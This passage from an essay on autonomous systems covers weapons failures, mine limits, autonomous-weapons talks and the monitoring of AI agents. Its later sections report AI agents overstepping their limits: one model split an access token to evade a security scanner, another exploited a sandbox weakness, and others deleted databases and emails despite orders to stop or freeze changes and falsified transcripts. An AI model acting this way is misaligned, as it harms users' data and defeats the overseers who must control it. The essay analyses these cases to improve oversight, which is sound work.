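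Hawley is not a neutral witness, because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. He reports that a member of the Army's investigation later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened. A general warning that crews will trust a machine too much is likely to come true eventually, and Hawley concedes that specialists like him can predict the kinds of error much better than their timing or frequency. But the other inquiries support his main finding. The Defense Science Board also reported that operators had learned to trust the software, and the British inquiry counted crew training among the causes.

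Some of the problems began during development, before any crew saw the system. Hawley complains that the Pentagon fixes a weapon's requirements at the start and delays most user testing until the design is nearly complete, when changes are expensive. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software development and purchasing contribute to military accidents, includes the 2003 shootings among its four cases. Better training could have taught crews to question the system's broad criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, but the crews could not have rewritten those criteria.

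### Whether a person is too slow

Defenders of automatic fire reply that a person is too slow to stop a missile, and for ballistic missiles this is largely right. At the speeds in GAO's report, a Scud covers 100 to 120 km in the minute that the Tornado crew had. Hawley, for all his criticism, agrees that nobody can approve each step of such an engagement, and that a large salvo would overwhelm a crew that tried. The results in 2003 also support automation. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and the Defense Science Board judged eight of the interceptions successful and the ninth probably so. None of the nine missiles caused damage or casualties.

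The events after White's death show the danger of restricting the system too much. The Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, forbade them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this took Patriot out of the fight, because there is often no time to get permission. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so his view was never tested.

But the reply does not apply to the Tornado, which was neither a ballistic missile nor part of a salvo. The Patriot crew had only a minute, but they could have used more of it, and the investigators thought a delay would probably have saved the aircraft. Waiting would have put the crew in more danger if the target had been an anti-radiation missile. Their superiors could have weighed that risk before the war by comparing the number of such missiles Iraq was likely to fire with the number of friendly aircraft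 that would fly past.

The F/A-18 shootdown is harder to dismiss, because the system was tracking what it had classified as a ballistic missile, and automation is most necessary against ballistic missiles. A rule that reserved automatic fire for them would not have saved White. Requiring human approval would not have helped much either if the person had seen only the same false track. Because the track came from interference, a second radar in another place might well have shown no missile, and computers can compare two radars in far less than a minute. The Defense Science Board found that the links and software for such comparisons were "simply not there".

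Several measures work at the machine's speed, so the choice is not only between a slow person and a fast machine. People can narrow the criteria for a hostile target in advance, as the British inquiry called for, and set aside safe corridors for returning aircraft, as the Defense Science Board recommended. They can also choose the mode to suit the expected attack, which they seldom have to do within a minute. The automatic mode was built for a massed attack, and nine missile engagements in 30 days did not amount to one, although a crew could not know that the next attack would be equally small.

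### Changes since 2003

The Royal Air Force adopted two remedies for the Tornado's undetected IFF failure. Every aircraft would exchange signals after take-off to confirm that its IFF equipment worked, and engineers would alter the Tornado so that any IFF failure triggered a cockpit warning. The Ministry of Defence reported in May 2004 that both changes were under way. Either would have alerted the crew to the failure, and procedures already existed for crews who knew their IFF had failed.

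The US Army changed less. By 2017, according to Hawley, it had accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added more oversight of decisions to fire, and begun training crews on cases like those of 2003. Trainees learned how to check why the system had classified a target as it had. The Air Force kept the authority to fire. But the Army had not substantially lengthened the training, and crews still moved on before they became proficient. When tests of new software departed from the script, crews still made the kinds of mistakes that had killed the three aircrew in 2003.

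Friendly fire has continued with other weapons. Task & Purpose reports that on 22 December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg fired at two Navy F/A-18s and destroyed one, whose crew ejected safely. According to *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025), a Navy investigation found that a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment had contributed to the incident.

Three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, local time, during the American campaign against Iran. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) states that Kuwaiti air defences shot them down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, and that all six crew ejected safely. The statement does not name the weapon, so it does not establish that Patriot was involved.

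## Weapons that keep working after contact is lost

A Patriot operator can abort a missile in flight, but nobody can call back a sea mine once the crew that laid it has left. The mine explodes against the next ship that touches it, whoever owns the ship. A mine can take only one action, so it is too simple to be an agent, but it still does harm out of its operator's reach. Governments have been writing rules since 1907 about how long mines may stay dangerous.

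### One hour at sea

Hague Convention VIII of 1907 forbids navies to lay unanchored contact mines unless the mines become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose from its mooring, and a torpedo must become harmless if it misses its target.

The one-hour limit starts when the crew stops controlling the mine, not when the mine enters the water. A crew that stays to watch its mines can keep them active, but after it leaves, they become harmless within an hour even if nobody ever learns that something has gone wrong. The limit also restricts the area at risk, since a loose mine in a 2-knot current drifts less than 4 km in an hour.

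The rest of the convention is weaker. Navies must do their utmost to make anchored mines harmless "within a limited time", which it doesn't specify, and to warn shipping once they stop watching a minefield, but only as soon as military needs allow. Countries without suitable mines promised to convert their stocks as soon as possible. The convention applies only if every country in the war has joined it, and according to a legal history, *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, it has never strictly applied in any war since. The word "contact" also in effect excludes modern influence mines, which can sense a ship without touching it. According to the same history, the convention still influenced customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states through practice.

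### Thirty days and 120 days on land

The rules for land mines contain more numbers. They are in the United Nations' *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), one of several protocols to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or cannot be aimed at soldiers alone. The strictest limits cover anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter from a distance. Each mine needs a mechanism that blows it up after a set time and a backup that disables it if the mechanism fails. For 1,000 activated mines, the limits are:

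after 30 days: 1,000 × 10% = 100 mines that have failed to self-destruct

after 120 days: 1,000 × 0.1% = 1 mine that can still "function as a mine"

Some of the 100 mines may already be inactive by then because their batteries have run down, which is how the backup usually works. If all 100 depend on the backup, it has to disable 99 of them. The word "activated" excludes mines that never armed themselves. A mine that no longer functions as a mine still contains explosive.

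Both limits are design requirements, so they do not guarantee the result in any particular minefield. If a design only just meets the 120-day limit, there is about a 26% chance that two or more mines out of 1,000 will still be working after 120 days.

Even so, the limits greatly reduce the danger. Suppose nobody clears or sets off any of the 1,000 mines for ten years. Ordinary mines that stayed active throughout would add up to 3.65 million days of active mines. Mines at the protocol's limits would add up to at most 42,530, even if the last one worked for the whole decade:

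1,000 × 30 + 100 × 90 + 1 × 3,530 = 42,530

The backup is a good safe default because it needs no signal and no decision. The mine needs electricity to fire, so it can no longer fire once its battery runs out.

The protocol has large exceptions. Soldiers may lay anti-personnel mines by hand without either mechanism if they fence, mark and guard the area and clear it before they leave. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol requires such mechanisms only "to the extent feasible" and sets no failure rates. It does not cover anti-ship mines at sea. The protocol took effect in December 1998 and has 106 parties, according to the United Nations' record for *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996*.

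### What a contractor found in Kuwait

Before these limits existed, American forces scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War, according to GAO's *Military Operations* (2002). The mines were set to destroy themselves after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. The Department of Defense claimed that the self-destruct mechanism was 99.99% reliable, so about 12 mines should have failed. A contractor that cleared one of seven sectors of the battlefield in Kuwait reported finding 1,977 that had failed.

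Part of that count is doubtful. It includes 746 anti-tank mines of a type fired by artillery, though American forces had recorded firing only 432. But nearly all the mines used in the war were Gators, which aircraft drop, and the contractor's figure for Gators alone gives

1,046 ÷ 116,770 ≈ 0.9%

That is about 90 times the claimed failure rate, and it counts failures from only one sector. Some defence experts suggested that the forces might have used many more mines than they recorded, but that cannot explain the whole gap. At the claimed rate, 1,046 failures would require more than 10 million Gators, and the United States took about 2.2 million mines of all kinds to the region. The contractor may have misidentified some mines, but the Pentagon's own project manager for mines had visited the clearance work and thought the records thorough and accurate.

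The U.S. Department of Defense objected that a draft of the report confused unexploded ordnance with landmines. The distinction is fair, since a mine that has failed to blow up may no longer work as a mine. GAO found that in a later test of another American system, 66 of 564 mines failed in some way, but only one failure was recorded as a dud that could still explode. Nobody measured how many of the mines in Kuwait would have met the 120-day limit. Some of the contractor's staff reported what they thought were Gators exploding more than a year after the war with no apparent trigger, and they suspected that the desert heat had set them off.

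The official figure had some basis in testing. Over 14 years, the Army had tested almost 67,000 self-destructing mines at a proving ground, and none had stayed live. That shows with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 22,000 stay live under those conditions. But the Army warned in its field manuals that the mines become less reliable on sand, snow, hillsides and hard surfaces, and one manual gave a self-destruct failure rate of 2 to 5%. More trials in the same place would not have revealed the problem, as with the F-22s, which had never crossed the date line in testing.

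The mines in Kuwait may still have met the protocol's 30-day limit. If each of the other six sectors had held as many failed Gators, the failure rate would have been about 6%, below the 10% allowed. The treaty limit is therefore a poor guide to what a careful manufacturer should achieve, but it is more realistic than the Pentagon's claim.

Failed mines also cause military problems. Some American commanders were reluctant to use mines at all where their own troops might later have to pass. Self-destruction helps deminers less than one would expect from the numbers, because they have to treat every mine they find as live. Human Rights Watch's *Self-Destructing Mines Still Pose Significant Risks for Civilians* (2004) accepts that self-destructing mines may be safer but argues that clearing them takes just as much time and money.

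### When the safe default is an explosion

In March 2026, images from the outskirts of Shiraz, in southern Iran, appeared to show American anti-tank mines of the kind scattered by Gator systems. CBS News' *U.S. appears to drop anti-tank mines in Iranian village near Shiraz* reports that Iranian state television said the devices had killed several people. CBS could not verify the images, and US Central Command declined to comment. Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) asked the Pentagon whether it had used the mines and what precautions it took against munitions that fail.

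Richard Weir of Human Rights Watch told CBS News that the self-destruct setting is dangerous because a mine may explode hours or days after landing, beside someone who does not know it is there. Like the submarine that surfaces under an ice shelf, the mine has a default action that is safe only if its surroundings are clear. A mine that deactivated instead of exploding would be less dangerous to a passer-by, but would leave explosive on the ground for someone to find.

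The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) rejects the claim that a timer can make an anti-personnel mine acceptable. The ICRC's *Measured in decades* (2026) points out that weather, moving soil and damage can keep a mine active longer than intended, and that a mine explodes under whoever disturbs it. Even a perfect timer would not prevent a child from stepping on the mine in its first hour.

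The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 follows this reasoning and bans all anti-personnel mines, with or without a timer. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), 162 countries are bound by it, but Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland withdrew in 2025 and 2026. Ukraine announced a suspension in July 2025, although the treaty does not permit one, and has used newly made anti-personnel mines, some of them delivered by drone. Mine Action Review's *Ukraine Clearing the Mines 2025* (2025) reports that the United States announced two transfers of self-destructing anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in late 2024.

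### A drone that loses its radio link

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead. It can circle over an area until it has a target, then destroys itself by flying into the target. An operator often controls it by radio, which an enemy can jam, so the maker or the crew has to decide before launch what the weapon will do if the signal is jammed.

| If the link fails, the weapon | Military cost | Remaining danger |
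|---|---|---|
| Returns to its crew | It needs half its energy for the way back, and may lead the enemy to the crew | An armed warhead arrives among friendly troops |
| Lands where it is | The enemy may capture and copy it | A live warhead lies on the ground |
| Disarms and crashes | The crew loses the weapon, so a jammer is a cheap defence | The disarming may fail, as it can in a mine |
| Continues its attack | The crew cannot save the weapon for a better target | Nobody can stop an attack on the wrong target |

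Suppose an enemy jams 60 of every 100 drones. If the jammed drones disarm, at most 40 can attack. If they continue, and their software picks the wrong object 5% of the time, 57 more reach proper targets and 3 hit something else. Whether that is acceptable depends on what those 3 hit, since hitting an ambulance is far worse than hitting a burnt-out truck.

"Continue" can also mean different things. The operator may already have marked a vehicle on the screen, leaving the software to steer the last stretch. A drone that loses its link 500 metres from the vehicle, flying at 100 km/h, hits it 18 seconds later. A person chose the target, although the situation can change in those 18 seconds. A weapon can also fly to stored coordinates, as cruise missiles do, which works for a bridge but not for a moving tank. The operator hands over the most authority when the weapon searches for a new target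 that fits a stored description. At 100 km/h, it can travel 50 km in half an hour and find things its operator never saw.

Drones on both sides of the war in Ukraine use software to follow a target that the operator has marked, because jamming is often worst close to the front. Ukraine's security service described a version with less human control after it attacked Russian air bases on 1 June 2025. It said that some of its drones had lost their signal, continued along a planned route and detonated automatically at the designated targets. This is the attacker's own account, and parked bombers are unusually suitable targets because they are large, stand still on a military base and are hard to mistake for anything else. Both armies also avoid radio jamming by using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, though the cable adds weight, limits the range and can snag or break.

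### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2021, a UN panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had used drones and loitering munitions a year earlier to pursue retreating fighters and their convoys. The panel listed the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter made by the Turkish company STM, among these weapons. It called the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapon and said such weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

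News organisations took this as possibly the first time a machine had killed people autonomously. The panel described what the weapons could do, but did not show that any Kargu-2 had chosen its own target or killed anyone without an operator's approval. It also wrote that the convoys were attacked remotely, which suggests that people may have been controlling at least some of the weapons. STM's chief executive replied that the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button.

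Neither account settles what happened. The manufacturer has an obvious reason to deny that its drone kills unsupervised, and its description of the intended use is not evidence of what operators did. Investigators can identify the model from wreckage and learn from photographs where it fell. To know who or what chose the target, they would also need the settings at launch, the operator's last command and the time the link ended. The explosion may destroy the munition's copy of those records, and the force that launched it has little reason to publish any others.

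The same problem affects newer cases. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in an attack, and that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike. Even the operator's honest testimony might therefore not settle the question. Outsiders cannot measure the delays in the harm model if they cannot tell whether the weapon failed, did what its crew intended or had a person in control throughout.

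### Limits on time and area

The main American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Testing must show that a weapon will complete its attacks within a time and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. A weapon that cannot do so must end the attack or get further input from the operator before continuing.

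The original 2012 version also required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle, if it lost contact, not select and attack targets that a person had not already chosen. A drone that follows a marked vehicle for 18 seconds would comply, unless it began searching for something else. Fully autonomous weapons are not subject to that restriction, but most need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The exceptions include supervised systems that defend bases and ships against fast or massed attacks, the kind of work for which Patriot crews used automatic mode.

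The directive sets no specific limit in hours or square kilometres. A commander may legitimately need different limits for a torpedo and a drone, but if the limits depend on the commander's intentions, broad intentions allow broad limits. The directive is also only a policy, so the department can rewrite it, although the 2023 version was still in use in early 2026, when OpenAI cited it in its agreement with the Pentagon. American policy on landmines shows how quickly such limits can be removed. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) reports that the Trump administration reversed earlier limits in 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that under a memo signed by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, officials would decide on limitations case by case.

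Since 2021, the Red Cross has called for a treaty banning autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict, and those designed or used to target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes restricting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and limiting the duration, area and scale of their use. Users would generally have to keep these weapons away from civilians and be able to supervise them, intervene in time and switch them off.

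Limits on duration and area cap what Scharre calls damage potential, the harm a weapon can do while nobody is correcting it. The two limits are closely related, because a drone that flies for longer can search more ground. At 100 km/h, a drone scanning a strip 200 metres wide can search 10 square kilometres in half an hour and 40 in two hours. The requirement to intervene in time is harder to reconcile with jamming. On a strict reading, a drone would have to stop searching once its link failed, however short its remaining flight. A more lenient rule might let it continue for a few minutes inside a small area that its operator had just checked, with the time limit replacing supervision. Armies would accept that more readily, but it would not protect a civilian who drove into the area a minute after the check.

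Opponents of a new treaty, Russia among them, argue that existing law is enough. Humanitarian law does already require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions, whatever the weapon. But the commander makes those judgements before launch, and they become less reliable the longer the weapon operates without contact. A road that was empty at noon may be full of refugees by two. The 1996 mine protocol prohibited indiscriminate use, yet states still thought it worth adding limits of 30 and 120 days on how long some mines could stay active.

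The history of mines also gives the opponents a better argument, that detailed rules can miss the next technology. The 1907 convention did not cover influence mines because its wording specified "contact" mines. The 1996 limits have lasted better because they specify how many mines may still work after a given time and let engineers choose the mechanism. A similar rule could limit how long a drone may search without a link, whatever software it runs.

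### Geneva, November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW for more than ten years. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. In March 2026, the Dutch chair of the expert group called progress urgent (Le Poidevin, 2026). He later told delegates that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that campaigners were already accusing leading countries of stalling. The group had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but left open whether it would be legally binding.

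Supporters of a treaty thought the text was ready. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a ban, counted over 70 states willing to negotiate from the draft, 66 of them parties to the convention. In October, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the convention's Seventh Review Conference, in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, open formal negotiations on binding rules.

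The proposal failed. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. Russia's procedural objections had already led to the cancellation of some formal sessions, according to diplomats cited in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), and the talks ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) reports that Ukraine, which uses such technology in a war for its survival, was among the states that supported or would have accepted a protocol.

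The conference instead gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, as calling this a "significant achievement", although Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026. The Red Cross said the conference had missed an opportunity. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the states have moved from discussing elements of an instrument to drafting one, but any one of them can still prevent it from becoming law in 2028.

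According to InfoCom, some observers and former military officials told reporters that states should be prepared to negotiate outside the convention. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did this after the 1996 compromise and had the Mine Ban Treaty a year later. They got a much stricter rule by not requiring every military power to consent, but Russia and the United States have never joined.

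## How much monitoring and intervention is needed

A treaty could cap how long an autonomous weapon runs unsupervised, but the operators of most other agents have to set their own limits and decide how many people and programs should monitor the agents.

| Case | Who noticed first | Detection delay | Recognition delay | Stopping delay | What ended the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Knight's staff and the stock exchange | About 5 minutes | Up to 40 minutes, including stopping | Part of the same 40 minutes | Knight stopped sending orders |
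| OpenAI's test agents, from 12 May 2026 | A team at OpenAI | 14 days | 55 days | Up to 9 days | Hugging Face cut off access, then OpenAI shut down the models |
| Agents on DSEWiki, 2026 | A moderator | 9 days | About 19 days, if OpenAI learned of it on 21 June | About 1 day, for the first wave | Probably OpenAI |
| Medicare portal, 2026 | OpenAI, in old records | Up to 54 days | Unknown | None | The agent's run was already over |
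| Cruise collision, 2023 | Nobody in time | – | – | – | The car came to rest |
| Waymo and school buses, from 2025 | Austin's school district and a news outlet | Unknown | Unknown | At least 128 days after the software update | Not settled |
| Deep Space 1, 1999 | NASA's team | Under 20 hours | 9 to 10 hours | Unknown, and not urgent | The team ended the experiment |
| Autosub2, 2005 | The operating team | Unknown | Cause never established | No means of stopping | Nothing, and the vehicle was lost |
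| Patriot clock, 1991 | Israeli forces | Unknown | 5 days for the clock error | 10 days | New software, a day after the attack |
| Patriot and friendly aircraft, 2003 | Nobody in time | – | – | – | Nothing, and the missiles hit |
| Failed mines in Kuwait, 1991 | A clearance contractor | Unknown | Disputed | Unknown | Clearance teams removed the mines |

No alarm designed for the failure gave the first sign in any of these cases. Outsiders noticed first in four of them, and in two nobody noticed while there was still time to act. The longest delay was in detecting the fault for the Medicare portal, in recognizing it for OpenAI's test agents, and in stopping it for Waymo's cars and the Patriot clock. An operator who copied the remedy from one case could therefore easily fail to shorten the longest delay in another.

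### A larger collection of failures

Eleven well-known cases can't show which kind of failure is common. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) draws on two public databases of AI incidents and selects 695 in which something broke down between an AI system and the people using or encountering it. It rates a system's autonomy as low if a person took part in each action, and as high if the system took the lead and people only delegated, approved or observed. Three of its 12 kinds of failure roughly match the three delays.

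| Kind of failure | All 695 incidents | 453 with low autonomy | 242 with high autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or people | 152 | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| People could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it in time | 60 | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
| Someone tried to stop the system or hand over to a person, and it did not work | 42 | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |

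One incident can count under several kinds, so the rows do not add up to 254 separate incidents. The counts also do not measure how often agents fail. The databases contain only failures that eventually became public, including the 152 "undetected" errors, so Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from differences between the counts.

The second row shows that having no chance to intervene is a common problem among the reported failures of autonomous agents. The jump from 1% to 22% is weaker evidence than it looks that autonomy causes the problem. Some of the jump follows from the definitions, since a person who takes part in every step nearly always has some chance to object. The high-autonomy incidents also come mostly from later years and involve different products.

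Wang and colleagues' collection contains an estimated three-quarters of the relevant database records. They checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records that their search had left out and found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests they missed about 228 in total. All 23 fitted the existing categories. They copied the databases on 17 June 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face.

### How much time a failure leaves

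An operator can work out how fast a response must be by deciding how much harm one failure may do:

time available = acceptable harm ÷ rate of harm

A retailer that could accept losing $5,000 to a purchasing agent that wastes $200 a minute has 25 minutes to stop it. It might allow ten minutes for an alert, ten for a person to understand it and five to switch the agent off. Knight lost $5,000 every three hundredths of a second on average, so only a limit built into the system could have kept its loss to that amount.

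Some AI agents leave people almost as little time to intervene. Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent that, during a routine task, deleted the main database of a company called PocketOS, along with its backups, in about nine seconds. The agent used an access token, a kind of password for programs, that was issued for managing web domains but also allowed deletion. No person could have read an alert and acted on it in that time. A token that didn't allow deletion would have prevented the loss without any monitoring.

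Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* proposes matching the strength of monitoring to how serious a failure would be, whether anyone could undo it, and what tools and memory the agent has. A payment or a deleted file usually can't be undone, so a check has to come before the action. The report counts work in a sandbox as reversible, which is right only as long as the effects of the agent's actions stay inside the sandbox.

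### How many agents one person can supervise

Researchers who study how people control robots have a formula for staffing. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich introduced it in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), and Jacob Crandall and colleagues developed it further two years later. Fan-out is the number of agents one person can supervise at once:

fan-out = (time an agent can run alone ÷ time each intervention takes) + 1

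If an agent can run alone for ten minutes and each intervention takes two minutes, one person can manage at most six agents, because they can help five others before the first needs help again. This limit assumes that the agents need help in turn and that the person loses no time switching between them.

Waymo has about 43 cars for each remote worker on duty. Assuming a request takes 30 seconds to handle, the formula requires each car to run alone for about 21 minutes between requests. At that speed, 70 workers can answer 140 requests a minute.

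A large pool of staff copes well as long as the cars need help independently of one another. Suppose requests arrive at random, take 30 seconds on average, and keep the staff busy 90% of the time. Standard queueing formulas give an average wait of just over a second for a pool of 70 people, and four and a half minutes for a single worker who is equally busy. A company with a large pool can therefore go for months with hardly any waiting and conclude it has plenty of staff.

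The trouble comes when one event affects the whole fleet, as the blackout did in San Francisco. If 3,000 cars send 300 requests a minute, the backlog after ten minutes is

(300 − 140) × 10 = 1,600

and a car at the back of the queue will wait more than 11 minutes. That slightly exaggerates the problem, because a car that is already waiting does not usually send another request. If each moving car asks once every ten minutes, about 1,000 cars are waiting after ten minutes, and the number levels off near 1,600. That is still more than half the fleet.

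Answering 300 requests a minute would take 150 people, more than half of whom would have nothing to do on most days. It is cheaper to have one person answer a question once for all the cars that share it, or to make sure cars can wait without causing harm. Where neither is possible, the size of the fleet should depend on the worst hour the staff can handle rather than on average demand.

### What users of AI agents do

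The best figures for software agents come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, typically works for about 45 seconds between human inputs. The longest 0.1% of these stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months.

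Longer runs do not automatically let one person supervise more agents. A user who needs 15 seconds to check 45 seconds of work can handle four agents, and so can a user who needs 15 minutes to check 45 minutes of work. The number rises only if checking time grows more slowly than working time, and a user who skims the work to save time has not really checked it.

Claude Code asks the user to approve each action unless the user turns that off. Anthropic found that new users let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of stretches of work compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to intervening when it matters.

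That is plausible, but the rise is small. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes from the same figures that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Users who approve fewer actions beforehand should also be expected to interrupt more, because they now see problems during the work that they would once have stopped at the approval step. Not every interruption catches a fault, either. Anthropic reports that 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and others came because the user wanted to take the next step themselves. Planting faults would be a better test of whether users notice serious ones.

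More worryingly, among outside customers' agents, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic points out that approving every step gets harder as the number of steps grows, which explains the pattern but doesn't make it safer. Claude Code did ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which helps when the agent detects its own uncertainty.

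### How many alarms people can check

Automatic monitors can read far more than people can, but people still have to deal with what the monitors flag. Suppose an operator runs a million tasks a day and its monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them. At ten minutes each, those 1,000 false alarms would take about 167 hours, or about 21 eight-hour shifts, every day.

If one run in 10,000 goes wrong and the monitor catches 90% of those, staff also receive 90 genuine alerts, so only about one alert in 12 is real. People who have dismissed 11 alarms in a row are poorly placed to judge the twelfth. A rule like OpenAI's, which pauses work unless staff can prove an alarm false within 30 minutes, would also halt a lot of sound work.

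A second automatic stage greatly reduces false alarms. If a fast first monitor flags 1% of sound runs, or about 10,000 a day, and a slower, more thorough one clears 99% of those, about 100 false alarms remain, which is two shifts of work. If each stage catches 95% of real failures, about 90 of the 100 real failures reach staff, so nearly half of all alerts are genuine. The second stage uses more computing, and the calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the two stages' mistakes are unrelated.

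Operators can also limit human approval to actions that can't be undone. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions in its sample appeared irreversible. At 30 seconds each, approving a million actions a day would take more than 1,000 eight-hour shifts, while approving only the 8,000 irreversible ones would take about eight shifts. The 0.8% figure is rough, because Claude classified the actions and Anthropic's staff could not read the underlying data. Reviewing only irreversible actions also misses harm that builds up through steps that each look harmless.

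### Judging a whole run

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives two examples from a model the company had built to work alone for very long periods. In one, a security scanner blocked the model from using an access token to fetch other systems' private solutions to a problem. The model split the token into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never detected the whole token. It wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

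In the other case, OpenAI had told the model to share its results from a public benchmark only in the company's internal chat, but the benchmark's own instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. This one spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and posted its results on GitHub. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited the method.

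OpenAI withdrew its staff's access to the model and built a monitor that follows the whole course of a run, pauses the session when something looks wrong and alerts the user. It then tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of past cases. OpenAI reports that they caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, without giving numbers, and that everything they missed was of low severity. That rating is generous for two of the misses. In one, the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it was allowed to shut down on the machine, and the command failed only because it timed out. In the other, the model had no good reason to log in to other machines belonging to its user, or to try to log in to some belonging to other employees, but it did both.

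After a pause, the user decides whether the agent continues. This is convenient because the user knows what the task was. But the user also wants the task finished, so after a serious alert a second person should have to agree before the agent continues.

OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026 and wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention since restoring access several weeks before. On the same day, the company linked other agents, which had no monitor, to the break-in at Hugging Face. The claim about circumvention may well be true of the model it describes, but an operator cannot use a monitor's record to judge runs that the monitor did not cover.

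### Records the agent cannot alter

Monitors and investigators depend on accurate records, and agents had falsified some of the transcripts from July. The basic protection is to have a separate machine write the record. The agent can send data to this machine but cannot log in to it, or edit or erase the record. Each entry can also carry a fingerprint, a short code calculated from that entry and the previous fingerprint. To hide a later change to an entry, someone would have to recalculate every fingerprint from that entry onward and also replace the copy of the latest one that the operator keeps elsewhere.

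This protects a true entry from later changes, but it doesn't help if the entry was false when the agent wrote it. To catch false entries, the operator needs two records from different sources, such as the agent's account of its commands and the computer's list of the commands that ran, and a program that compares them. A mismatch is worth an alert even if neither record looks suspicious.

Wang and colleagues found that neither public incident database records how autonomous a system was, how many actions it took between the last human input and the harm, whether any of its actions required approval, or whether the result could be undone. Without those details, researchers can't work out the three delays for most incidents or say which safeguard would have helped.

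### Who can stop an agent, and how much of it

A person who notices a fault also needs the means and the authority to act. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh studied a computational biology laboratory where researchers test how well AI agents do ordinary laboratory work. They argue that supervision has four conditions: knowing what the agent can do, seeing what it does, controlling it and intervening in time. A pause button meets only part of the last condition. The researchers they observed run set tasks and examine the outputs and logs afterwards, rather than watching the agents continuously. Closer review sometimes shows that an agent reached its result by a shortcut or from misaligned data. These researchers are specialists whose job is to find such faults, so ordinary users can hardly be expected to do better.

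Passi and Singh also warn that a company can make an employee responsible for an agent without giving that employee the time, training or power to supervise it. The employee then takes the blame for failures that others built in. The Patriot officer whom an Army board wanted to reprimand was in much the same position.

Even a user who acts at once may fail to stop an agent. According to Wang and colleagues, a director of alignment at Meta saw an agent called OpenClaw start deleting her emails in bulk and repeatedly told it from her phone to stop. It continued until she reached her computer and ended the program, and by then it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. In another case, an agent from the programming company Replit deleted a customer's live database although the customer had ordered a freeze on all changes. Both users gave their orders through the same channel as ordinary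 instructions, where the agent could fail to follow them. A reliable stop acts on the computer, the network or the agent's permissions, so it does not depend on the agent following an instruction.

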